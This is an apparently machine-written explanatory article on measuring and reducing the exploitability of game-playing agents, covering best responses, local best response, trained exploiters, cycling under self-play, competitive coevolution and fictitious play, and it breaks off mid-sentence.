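# Population-based and game-theoretic training to reduce agent exploitability

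## What is exploitability, and how is it measured?

An agent's exploitability is, roughly, how much an opponent could win by playing the best possible strategy against it. Many agents for competitive games learn by self-play, in which they train against their own current policy. Self-play has produced very strong players, but an agent can beat every opponent it has met and still lose repeatedly to one trained only to beat it. Population-based and game-theoretic training are overlapping families of methods that aim for low exploitability. Population-based methods keep many policies and train against mixtures of them. Game-theoretic methods start from algorithms that provably approach an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit.

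### Best responses and the value of a game

The exact definition of exploitability comes from the theory of two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Examples are chess, Go and heads-up (two-player) poker. Schmid (2021) considers only these games in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, partly because the guarantees below don't hold with more than two players.

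A player's policy (game theorists say strategy) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the player can face. A policy is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same situation, and mixed if it randomises. The best response to a fixed policy is whichever policy scores highest against it.

Take rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, and a player who chooses Rock 50% of the time, Paper 30% and Scissors 20%. Each possible reply earns the following per game:

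| Reply | Wins | Loses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Always Paper | 50% | 20% | +0.3 |
| Always Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

Always-Paper is the best response and earns 0.3 points a game. No mixture does better, because a mixture earns a weighted average of the numbers in the last column. Schmid shows more generally that any fixed policy has at least one deterministic best response. Against a player who chooses each action a third of the time, every reply, including the best response, earns 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

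The uniform policy therefore has the best worst case of any policy in this game, so it is the maximin policy. Suppose one player had to announce a policy before the other chose. If only deterministic policies were allowed, the announcer would lose every time. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of announcement does not matter in two-player zero-sum games if players may randomise. The highest expected payoff that one player can guarantee then equals the lowest to which the other can limit them. This payoff is called the value of the game, and it is zero for rock-paper-scissors.

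A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. In two-player zero-sum games, a policy is part of an equilibrium exactly when it maximizes the player's worst-case payoff. Schmid gives a short argument that equilibrium policies have this property. In an equilibrium the opponent is already playing a best response, so a player's current payoff is also its worst-case payoff. If some other policy had a better worst case, switching to it would raise the player's payoff, and the pair would not have been an equilibrium. A player can therefore use its policy from any equilibrium against any opponent and still expect at least the value of the game.

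### Hidden information

Rock-paper-scissors is also a game of imperfect information if the players move in sequence and the second player cannot see the first player's move. The second player is in one of three positions (after Rock, after Paper or after Scissors) but cannot tell which. These positions form an information set, which is the set of all positions that a player cannot tell apart given what it has seen. A policy must therefore give the same action probabilities at every position in an information set.

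In chess, each information set contains a single position, so the game has an optimal deterministic policy. Games with hidden information may have no such policy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any deterministic policy loses every game to its best response.

Hidden information makes best responses harder to find, as Kuhn poker shows. Two players put one chip each in the pot and receive one card each from a deck of Jack, Queen and King. If the first player bets another chip, a second player holding the Queen can fold and lose one chip, or call and either win two against a Jack or lose two against a King. Suppose the first player always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack one time in three. Three in four of the bets come from a King, so calling loses one chip on average, the same as folding. If the first player bluffs two times in three, only 60% of the bets come from a King,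 so calling loses 0.4 chips on average and the best response is to call every time.

The best move depends on how the opponent would have played each hand it might hold. Schmid's best-response procedure accounts for this with two passes through the game tree. The downward pass uses the opponent's fixed policy to compute how likely each position is within its information set. The upward pass then picks the action with the highest expected payoff at each information set.

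### The formula

Most games treat their two seats differently: somebody moves first, and in poker the forced bets are unequal. Researchers therefore score a pair of policies, π₁ for seat one and π₂ for seat two. Write u for seat one's expected winnings. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define exploitability as

exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ × [ max over π₁′ of u(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of u(π₁, π₂′) ]

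The max term is what a best response wins from seat one against π₂, and the negated min term is what one wins from seat two against π₁. Half their sum is what a worst-case opponent earns per game if it plays half its games in each seat.

Some invented numbers show how this relates to the value of the game. Suppose perfect play earns +0.1 in seat one and −0.1 in seat two. An agent whose worst results are +0.05 in seat one and −0.14 in seat two falls short by 0.05 and 0.04, an average of 0.045. The formula gives the same figure without using the game's value. Best responses to the agent earn 0.14 from seat one and −0.05 from seat two, and half their sum is 0.045. The value cancels because it is positive for one seat and negative for the other. This is convenient because, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, finding the value of a game is in general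 as hard as solving it.

An agent has zero exploitability if its best-responding opponent averages zero over the two seats. Every other opponent then averages zero or less, so none can do better than tie in the long run over both seats. The agent may still lose on average from the worse seat, and it may lose any single game. In rock-paper-scissors, the 50/30/20 policy played in both seats has exploitability (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3, and the uniform policy has zero.

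Reported values can differ by a factor of two between papers because some use different definitions. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026), for instance, uses NashConv, which is the same sum without the halving. Poker researchers usually measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game, or mbb/g. For scale, a bot that immediately folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g.

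Exploitability measures an agent's worst case, but not how hard that case is to find. Schmid illustrates this with chess, as do Timbers and colleagues. A strong player with one losing line that an opponent can force is as exploitable as a player that always resigns, because each loses every game to its best response. According to Rudolph and colleagues, however, low exploitability in large games tends to go with reliable wins in practice, even when it is above zero.

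### Why a high win rate is weak evidence

In a population where half the opponents always play Rock and half always play Scissors, the 50/30/20 player wins an average of 0.1 per game against the first group and 0.2 against the second. The uniform policy averages zero against every opponent. A ranking by results would therefore put the exploitable policy on top, as would any training process that scored policies against this population. The results would not reveal its weakness unless the population included a Paper player.

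Opponents that never appeared in training are one half of the problem, and non-transitivity is the other. A can beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A, so match results need not line up into a single order, and the order they seem to show depends on who took part. (The same property can send self-play round in circles.)

Head-to-head results can understate how exploitable a trained agent is. Timbers and colleagues used A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an agent on Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards. A near-equilibrium policy beat the agent by 0.72 per game, about 30% of the roughly 2.4 per game that a best response would have won. The agent was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing actions at random.

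Direct matches and exploitability can also rank agents differently. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested entrants from that year's computer poker competition. Act1, the least exploitable bot by their measure, had lost its direct match to Slumbot, a more exploitable one. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, found two agents for a collectible card game that were almost evenly matched, at 50.5% to 49.5%. An attacker trained against each in turn won 90% of its games against one and 62% against the other. The search settings differed between the match and the attack, so the 28-point gap is approximate, but it is large enough that the match result was a poor guide to exploitability. The starkest case may be *VGC-Bench* (2025), a Pokémon benchmark. Its best agent won games against a player who had qualified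 for the world championships, while trained exploiters beat the top-rated agent in each of four settings about 100% of the time.

### Exact computation

In a small enough game, one can calculate the best response directly. The two-pass procedure visits the whole game tree, so its running time grows with the size of the game. Timbers and colleagues report a time of 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, which has 1,398 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code for five games with millions of information sets each, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves, and it finishes in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. The calculation is barely feasible for limit hold'em, a poker game with fixed bet sizes and some 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets. No-limit hold'em, where players choose their bet sizes, has around 6 × 10¹⁶¹, which is far too many to traverse.

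Linear programming can also compute exploitability exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to solve for best responses, then averages how much each player would gain by switching to their best response. In a zero-sum game, this average equals the formula above.

Only an exact calculation or a mathematical proof about the algorithm can give an upper bound on exploitability. The exact calculation requires the agent's full policy, with a probability for every action at every information set. Agents that compute their moves during play complicate this calculation, because they may behave differently from one game to the next depending on what they have already computed. Schmid warns that such an agent can use a perfect equilibrium solver at every move and still be highly exploitable.

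### Local best response

For no-limit poker, Lisý and Bowling devised local best response (LBR), a substitute that takes little compute. LBR plays hands against the bot being tested and can look up the bot's action probabilities. It starts by treating every two-card hand the bot could hold as equally likely. Whenever the bot acts, LBR multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the bot would take that action with it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This update applies Bayes' rule exactly.

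LBR is approximate in how it chooses its own action. It looks one action ahead and assumes that, unless the bot folds immediately, both players will check or call to the end. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and LBR would win an estimated 55% of showdowns, so checking is worth 5.5 chips. Suppose also that a bet of 10 would make the bot fold 40% of the time, and that LBR would win 45% of showdowns against the remaining hands. The bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1 chips, so LBR bets.

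Lisý and Bowling tested local best response (LBR) on a bot that always calls. The true best response waits until all the cards are dealt, then bets everything whenever it is ahead, and wins about 50 big blinds a hand. LBR won 34 when it could bet from the start, because it bet its whole stack as soon as it became the favourite. It won 49 when it had to wait until the third betting round, whereas a true best response could never do better with fewer options.

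A poor result for LBR is only weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. Lisý and Bowling also tested a bot that distinguished every card but had learned only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot, and bet everything. Restricted to the same actions, LBR lost 536 mbb/g, although an exact best response under that restriction wins 90. When allowed 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403. *DeepStack* (2017) later reported that LBR lost more than 350 mbb/g to its poker agent. The paper left open whether the agent was much less exploitable than earlier bots or whether finding its weaknesses requires looking further ahead.

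### Trained exploiters

LBR depends on a rule of thumb about poker, but the general method does not. It freezes one player's policy, trains a new agent (the exploiter) against it with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, and records what the exploiter wins. Because the frozen player is now part of the environment, the game becomes a single-agent learning problem. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a no-limit poker benchmark, includes an exploiter of this kind alongside LBR. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), on an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trains a separate exploiter for each seat, since a weakness in one position may not exist in another.

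Timbers and colleagues strengthened the exploiter with search. Before each move, it samples hands the opponent might hold, weighted by the opponent's known policy, and plays out continuations. They hid the opponent's actual cards from the exploiter because seeing them might let it win more than any legitimate player could, and its winnings would then not be evidence of exploitability.

Trained exploiters and local best response (LBR) both give a lower bound on exploitability, because each is a single legal opponent and exploitability is the maximum expected winnings over all legal opponents. If an exploiter wins an average of 0.2 per game, exploitability is at least 0.2. If it wins nothing, another exploiter might still win. Researchers can therefore run several exploiters and keep the best result, provided they measure that exploiter again on fresh games so that luck does not inflate the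 figure.

How loose the bound is depends on the agent being tested and the method used. In Leduc poker, the neural-network exploiter of Timbers and colleagues recovered 86% of the exact exploitability against a random player and 93% against the A2C agent. In no-limit poker with four permitted actions, it recovered 99% against a random player, compared with 65% for LBR. Against the bot that always calls, it recovered 69%, while LBR, whose built-in assumption matches that bot's behavior exactly, recovered 99%.

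The exploiter did worse in chess. It beat an early version of a chess agent modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, but failed against versions with at least twice the training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never won a game against these versions and so had nothing to learn from. The failure probably reflects the exploiter's weakness more than the agent's strength, because even with search the agent could not beat the open-source engine Stockfish above level 5.

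When researchers use exploiters to compare agents, an agent that is merely hard to learn against will look robust. Any such measurement depends on the attacker and its training budget. Timbers and colleagues see some use in this, because the amount of training an exploiter needs gives some indication of how hard a weakness is to find, which exploitability doesn't measure. Their Go exploiter eventually beat its target at every search setting they tried, but it took significantly longer when the target searched more before each move.

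## Why does training by competition go in cycles or stall?

When two agents train against each other, every improvement by one changes the problem the other has to solve. Both can learn well at each step and still cycle through the same strategies, or stop improving long before they play well. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of how this happens.

### Two learners in rock-paper-scissors

Multiplicative weights is one of the simplest learning rules for games. After each round, a player multiplies each action's probability by e^(η × payoff), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The payoff is what the action earns on average against the opponent's current policy, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size.

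Suppose player one starts with the 50/30/20 mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors, player two starts with the uniform policy, and both use η = 1. In round 1 player one doesn't change, because every action earns zero against a uniform opponent. For player two, Paper earns 0.3, Rock −0.1 and Scissors −0.2, so it moves to 29% Rock, 44% Paper and 27% Scissors. Scissors is now player one's best action, and in round 2 player one shifts towards it. Ten rounds go as follows, with percentages in the order Rock/Paper/Scissors:

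| After round | Player one | Player two | Exploitability of the pair | Product of the six probabilities (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/30/20 | 33/33/33 | 0.15 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 44/32/24 | 25/55/20 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 19/34/47 | 21/62/17 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 7/27/66 | 38/33/29 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 8/41/50 | 59/8/33 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 16/65/19 | 40/3/57 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Player two moves to Paper, player one to Scissors, player two to Rock, player one to Paper, and player two to Scissors, which sends player one back towards Rock. Each move raises the player's payoff against the policy it has just faced, but after ten rounds the pair is more than three times as exploitable as it was at the start.

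### Why the players never settle

If the players adjust continuously instead of in jumps, multiplicative weights turns into the replicator equation, which biologists use as a model of natural selection:

rate of change of an action's probability = its probability × (its payoff − the player's average payoff)

Dividing by the probability gives the rate of change of its logarithm, which is the action's payoff minus the player's average payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs of the three actions always sum to zero, since whatever the opponent plays, one action wins, one loses and one draws. The sum of a player's three log-probabilities therefore changes at a rate of −3 times the player's average payoff. One player's winnings are the other's losses, so the changes in the two players' sums cancel, and the product of all six probabilities stays constant.

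Because the product stays constant, the players can't converge to equilibrium. At equilibrium the product is (1/3)⁶, or 0.00137, its largest possible value, so players who start at 0.00111 never reach equilibrium. They also can't drift to a deterministic policy, where the product would be zero, so they keep orbiting the equilibrium.

The product falls in the table because the players take steps of finite size. The rescaling in each round divides by the average of e^(η × payoff). Because the exponential curves upward, that average is larger than e^(η × average payoff) whenever the actions earn different amounts. Each round therefore reduces the product slightly more than the continuous version would, and the orbit spirals outward. A smaller η slows the spiral but doesn't stop it.

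The same drift occurs in other games. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) recounts earlier proofs that play under multiplicative weights moves to the boundary, where some action's probability is close to zero, and then fluctuates erratically near it, even if the game's equilibrium uses every action. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that a randomised version of the rule also ends up at the boundary in every non-trivial two-player zero-sum game.

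### The general result

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that cycling occurs across a whole family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". A player using such a rule keeps a running total of what each action would have earned. It then plays the mixture of actions that maximizes its expected total minus a penalty, the regularizer, for concentrating on a few actions. An entropy penalty gives multiplicative weights, and a penalty on the squared probabilities gives a rule closer to gradient ascent.

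These rules learn very well by the usual measure, regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by always playing one particular action. In continuous time, the average regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t, whatever the opponent does. For multiplicative weights with three actions, the constant is ln 3, about 1.1. In two-player zero-sum games, low regret for both players means that their time-averaged policies approach an equilibrium. But low regret does little to constrain the policies they use at any given moment.

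The theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The proof has three steps:

1. It follows the differences between the actions' running totals. A player's totals change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's policy, so the motion preserves volume: a cloud of starting points can stretch and bend, but it can't shrink to a point.
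2. It finds a quantity that never changes, which for multiplicative weights in rock-paper-scissors amounts to the product above. This keeps the differences within bounds.
3. It applies a theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890, while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity: a volume-preserving motion that stays within bounds keeps coming back to its starting region.

The result still holds when the players use different regularizers, and it extends to networks of players in which each pair plays a zero-sum game.

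If the equilibrium leaves out some actions, players gradually stop using them and keep cycling among the rest. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action, Forfeit, that lost to the other three, both players would abandon it and then cycle among rock, paper and scissors as before. Training can converge only when the game has a single equilibrium and no player randomises in it.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues assume continuous time and exact payoffs, so their theorem can't predict how often a neural network that learns from sampled games will cycle. It does show that cycling can happen even when neither learner makes a mistake. Two remedies follow from the mathematics. One is to use the average of the policies instead of the latest one. The other is to add a different kind of regularization, which pulls the current policy towards a reference at every step. Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki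 (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, simulated a biased rock-paper-scissors game. Replicator play formed a closed loop, but adding a pull of this kind made it converge to a point near the equilibrium.

### Evolving an opponent

Researchers who evolved programs by simulated natural selection saw the same behavior years before these proofs. In their field, competitive coevolution, two populations evolve side by side, and each individual's fitness, or score, depends on how well it does against the other population.

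*Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) made the method popular by using it to search for short sorting networks, a problem unrelated to games. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the items in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For 16 items, people had found networks of 65 steps in 1962, 63 in 1964, and 62 and then 60 in 1969.

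Hillis evolved 65,536 sorting networks at a time for up to 5,000 generations. He scored each network on a sample of lists and bred from the better half. The best network he found this way had 65 steps. Populations got stuck on decent designs that they could improve only by first making them worse. Also, after a few generations almost every viable network sorted most of the lists, so the tests were too easy to separate good networks from slightly better ones.

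He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for every list that its opposing network failed to sort. Once many networks shared a weakness, parasites that exposed it multiplied. The best network now had 61 steps, one more than the record. Runs with fixed criteria tended to stall after a few hundred generations, but runs with parasites showed no sign of stalling after tens of thousands. Hillis called the results preliminary, and he reported the best network from each method instead of the spread of results over many runs.

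Constant change helped Hillis partly because sorting has a fixed standard. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones can sort any list of the same length, so 65,536 tests are enough to check a 16-item network, and Hillis could recognise a good one however the parasites changed. Two learners in a game have no such standard, because each is tested only against the other.

### What counts as progress?

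Without an outside standard, a win rate is almost useless for measuring progress. If both sides improve at the same speed, each keeps winning about half its games. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. The win rate can be just as flat when two populations are cycling through strategies instead of improving.

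To check for progress, Cliff and Miller in the 1990s played each generation's champion against the earlier champions of the opposing population. Nolfi and Floreano extended this to a tournament among the champions of all generations. If progress is steady, every champion beats all earlier opponents. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon ran a smaller version on two populations of simulated creatures that fought over a cube for 500 generations. They sampled roughly every tenth champion, which cut the tournament from 250,000 contests to 2,500.

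The tournament revealed forgetting, where descendants can no longer beat opponents that an ancestor could beat. In one run, the population settled early on a single type of creature, and later champions were mostly small variations on it. Two of the sampled champions could beat a group of opponents that none of the others could, but neither passed this ability on to the champions sampled after it.

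Miconi distinguished three kinds of progress, which Simione and Nolfi (2019) define as follows. Local progress means improving against current opponents, historical progress against past ones, and global progress against new ones. The players in the table make local progress in every round but no historical progress over a full cycle. Low exploitability is a stricter requirement than any of these, because it depends on how an agent does against the opponent that best exploits it, past or future.

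Simione and Nolfi reported that no competitive coevolution experiment had yet shown long-term global progress. The most common outcome was a cycle in which populations repeatedly abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies.

### Disengagement and mediocre stability

Watson and Pollack studied these failures in minimal games where each individual is just a number or a short list of numbers, so an observer always knows its true quality. In the simplest game, the larger number wins. If one population holds numbers from 10 to 20 and the other from 60 to 70, every member of the second beats every member of the first. All scores within a population are then equal, so selection cannot favor any individual and both populations drift at random.

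Disengagement occurs when one side always wins and neither side gets any signal about how to improve. It probably also explains why Timbers and colleagues' chess exploiter failed against the stronger agents.

Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), proposed making parasites less virulent. Natural parasites that kill every host run out of hosts, and many successful ones are mild. In the same way, a parasite in their scheme earns the most by beating many of its opponents but not all. One formula with this property is

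fitness = 2(x/v) − (x/v)²

where x is the share of contests that the parasite wins and v sets the virulence. With v = 1, fitness keeps rising until the parasite wins everything. With v = 0.75, a parasite that wins three-quarters of its contests has a fitness of 1, while one that wins them all gets only 0.89, the same as one that wins half. Selection then favors opponents that still leave the other side something to learn from.

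Cartlidge and Bullock found that moderating parasites helped in a simple model, and their runs on sorting networks suggested that it can help on practical problems too. But a moderated parasite no longer looks for a best response, so although it may make a good training partner, its winnings are a weaker measure of how exploitable the other side is.

Training can also stall while the two sides are evenly matched. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites 1998 work by Ficici and Pollack on equilibria in which both sides stop innovating, called mediocre stable states. For example, two chess programs might both learn to repeat moves until the game is drawn. If every small change to either program makes it lose, neither will change, although both play badly. The pair looks stable only because neither program's search has found the better replies that exist.

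### Overspecialization

An agent overspecializes when it learns to beat its training opponents in ways that fail against others. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) measured this in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which players write short programs, called warriors, in an assembly-like language. A simulator places the warriors in the same memory and runs them in turn. A warrior can overwrite its opponent's code, and the last one running wins.

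Kumar and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and mutate warriors. To stop the search from narrowing too early, they grouped the warriors by how many threads each one started and how much memory it touched, and kept the best warrior in each group. The search did markedly worse without this grouping.

They first evolved one warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior won or tied, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them. The search could find a warrior to counter nearly every opponent, but most of these warriors worked against few others.

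Rosin and Belew addressed this problem in the 1990s with competitive fitness sharing, which makes a win worth more if few other players achieve it. If nine players beat opponent A and only one beats opponent B, each win over A is worth 1/9 of a point and the win over B is worth a full point. A player with a rare skill can therefore survive even if it loses most of its other games. Their shared sampling method applies similar reasoning to the choice of opponents. When testing against everyone would take too much computation, it picks a small group of opponents that beat different players, to expose as many weaknesses as possible.

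### Remembering past opponents

Training needs some kind of memory to avoid forgetting and cycling. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes both problems, along with training collapse, to the lack of an evaluation reference that is stable yet keeps improving. Rosin and Belew's hall of fame, an early attempt at such a reference, stores past champions and requires new individuals to play against them as well as current opponents.

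Nolfi and Floreano tested the hall of fame on simulated predators and prey. Miconi and Channon report that it produced a steadier arms race, in which new individuals were significantly better at beating their own ancestors. But in some circumstances, individuals evolved with the hall of fame lost to individuals evolved without it. The hall of fame improved historical progress (performance against ancestors) but somewhat reduced global progress (performance against opponents in general), because it contained only opponents from a single run.

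In the newer and larger Core War experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran 96 lineages, each starting from a different human-written warrior. In every round, the language model evolved a new warrior to beat the champions of the last K rounds. Raising K from 1 to 10 cut the number of non-transitive triplets among the champions by 77%. Part of the drop may come from slower change, since each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents when K is larger.

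They also tested for global progress against 317 human-written warriors that weren't training opponents. On average, the share that a warrior could beat or tie rose over the rounds for every value of K, including K = 1. So in Core War even a short memory produced more general warriors, while a longer one mainly reduced the cycling. Warriors from separate lineages also came to behave more alike while their code stayed just as varied, although the trend was weak and only appeared across many runs. One of the best warriors beat 80% of the human-written ones. That is good global progress by Miconi's standard, but the warrior still failed to beat dozens of known opponents, and nobody trained an exploiter against it.

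A hall of fame also has to combine results against many opponents into one score, and a simple average can hide a serious weakness. De Jong points out in *The challenge of accurate evaluation* that changing the opponents over time doesn't by itself guarantee overall progress. He describes Pareto-coevolution, which treats each opponent as a separate objective instead of averaging the results. One policy replaces another only if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. An archive built on this rule keeps every policy that has a unique strength.

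The rule is too cautious in non-transitive games. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing Rock scores 0 against Rock, −1 against Paper and +1 against Scissors, while the uniform policy scores 0 against all three. Neither policy replaces the other, so the archive keeps both and does not mark the uniform policy as the unexploitable one.

Ficici and Pollack's Nash memory deals with this by storing a mixture of policies. It keeps a set of policies and computes the equilibrium of the small game in which players may choose only from that set. A new policy joins the set if it beats the equilibrium mixture, and the algorithm then recomputes the mixture. Suppose the set contains only Rock. Paper beats Rock, so it joins and gets all the weight in the mixture. Scissors then beats Paper and joins too. With all three in the set, the equilibrium is the uniform mixture, and no policy can beat it.

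This works only if Rock is still in the set when Scissors arrives. If the algorithm had deleted Rock when its weight fell to zero, Scissors would take over, Rock would come back to beat it, and the cycle would start again. The Nash memory therefore keeps a second store of policies that have dropped out of the mixture, but a store of limited size can still lose a policy that would be useful later. Because an algorithm can find an equilibrium and then lose it, Benford and Lehre have developed a method for proving when a coevolutionary algorithm will reliably retain one.

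## Does training against the average of past opponents work?

Training against the average of past opponents works in two-player zero-sum games, as long as each player keeps its average policy and not just its latest one. The oldest method of this kind is fictitious play, which Brown described in a 1949 RAND Corporation memorandum, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, and published more widely in 1951. In each round, each player finds a best response to the average of its opponent's past policies, then adds that response to its own average, which weights every round equally. Brown had the players update in turn, but nearly all later researchers had them update at the same time, as Berger (2007) recounts in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*.

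### Five rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose both players open with Rock and then update simultaneously. They face the same history, so they make the same moves, and one row per round describes them both:

| Round | Both play | Rock/Paper/Scissors so far | Best response to the average | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1/0/0 | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1/1/0 | Paper | 1/2 |
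| 3 | Paper | 1/2/0 | Paper or Scissors | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1/2/1 | Scissors | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1/2/2 | Scissors | 1/5 |

Only the average policy becomes less exploitable. The latest policy is always a single action, which is as exploitable in round 5 as in round 1.

Whether this pace can last depends on each action's running total, which is what it would have earned against all past moves. The exploitability of the average is the highest total divided by the number of rounds, and in the table the highest total is always 1. While the players repeat an action, its total doesn't change, because it draws with itself. The total of the action that beats it rises by 1 each round until the two are equal, as happened with Scissors after round 3. If the players always break such ties by switching to the new action, the highest total stays at 1 and exploitability after t rounds is always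 exactly 1/t.

If a tie goes to the action already in use, the players switch only when another action's total payoff is a point higher, so the highest total rises. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) analyzes the case where ties always go to Rock before Paper and to Paper before Scissors. Two of the three switches in each cycle then raise the highest total by 1. As it rises, the next action starts further behind, so the runs get longer: one Rock, three Papers, five Scissors, seven Rocks and so on. Exploitability at the end of each cycle is 2/(3√t), where t is the number of rounds played. After 900 rounds it is 1/45, compared with 1/900 under the more favorable tie-breaks.

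### Robinson's proof

Brown conjectured that the averages always approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and Robinson proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951). Her proof covers both alternating and simultaneous updates, although the alternating version seemed to converge faster in her numerical examples.

The proof tracks the gap, the total that the two players' best responses would have won over the whole history. Exploitability is the gap divided by 2t, where t is the number of rounds, so it goes to zero if the gap grows more slowly than t. Robinson argued by induction on the size of the game. If each player has only one action, the gap is always zero. For larger games, Robinson assumed the result for every smaller game formed by deleting actions, and divided the history into long blocks of equal length.

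In some blocks, at least one action is never a best response. Play in these blocks is the same as in a smaller game without that action, so the gap grows very little per round. In the other blocks, every action is a best response at some point, so its total equals the best total at that moment. No total can change by more than the largest payoff in a round, so all the totals are still fairly close together when the block ends. The gap is then at most four times the largest payoff times the block length, whatever happened earlier. After any number of rounds, the gap is therefore at most a fixed cap plus a small amount per round, and longer blocks make that amount as small as one likes.

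The result does not hold in all games. Berger cites a game by Lloyd Shapley, with three actions per player and payoffs that do not sum to zero, in which the averages never converge.

### How slow can it be?

Robinson proved convergence without giving a rate, but Daskalakis and Pan (2014) note in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* that her argument implies one. In a game with m actions for one player and n for the other, exploitability after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). If each player has ten actions, the exponent is −1/18, and halving this bound takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is t^(−1/2) in every game. Halving exploitability would then take only four times as many rounds, regardless of the number of actions.

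Daskalakis and Pan disproved the conjecture as Karlin stated it, with players free to break ties however they like. In their game, both players name a number from 1 to n, and the second pays the first one point if the numbers match. They built a slow sequence of play for n = 2 by always choosing the tied action that widened the gap most. They nested it inside a sequence for n = 3, that one inside a sequence for n = 4, and so on, which gives a convergence rate of t^(−1/n). The construction needs an adversary to break the ties, and Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed in 2021 that the same game converges at Karlin's rate if each player breaks ties in a fixed order.

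Wang's ten-action game needs no adversary, because no ties occur after the first move. Play rotates among three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and payoffs between the copies cancel enough of the progress that each visit is almost a fresh start. By round t there have been about t^(1/3) visits, the latest lasting about t^(2/3) rounds. Each visit raises the highest total by roughly the square root of its length, which is about t^(1/3) for the latest, so the highest total reaches about t^(2/3). Dividing by t gives exploitability of about t^(−1/3).

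Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, generalized this. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which exploitability falls as t^(−1/k), again without ties after a set first move. With k = 8, each player has 76 actions, and halving exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds. So no single power of t bounds the convergence of fictitious play in all games. They checked the main construction in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

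These games were deliberately constructed, so they don't show that fictitious play is this slow in ordinary games. Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations on games with random payoffs were consistent with Karlin's rate. The slowness also depends on the players moving in discrete steps. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites Christopher Harris's proof that a continuous-time version converges at a rate of 1/t. It also describes newer variants such as anticipatory fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's past moves plus the move the opponent would make next.

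### Averaging in games with many decisions

Poker, unlike rock-paper-scissors, involves many decisions, so applying Brown's method to it directly would mean treating each complete plan for the game as a single action. In Kuhn poker, the first player has six information sets (one for each card at the start, and one for each card after checking and facing a bet). With two choices at each, that makes 64 plans, and every further two-choice information set doubles the number. By contrast, a policy that gives action probabilities at each information set needs only six numbers.

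Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, worked out how to run fictitious play on these compact policies. The two-pass calculation that Schmid describes finds the best response. Averaging the policies is harder, as the following example shows.

Suppose the first player holds the Queen and has used two policies equally often. One checks 90% of the time and always calls a bet after checking. The other checks 10% of the time and always folds to a bet. Averaging them separately at each information set gives a player that checks half the time and calls half the time. But in the original games, the player called 90% of the bets it faced after checking, because nine in ten of those checks came from the first policy.

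The average must therefore weight each policy by its reach probability, the chance that the player's own choices lead to the information set in question:

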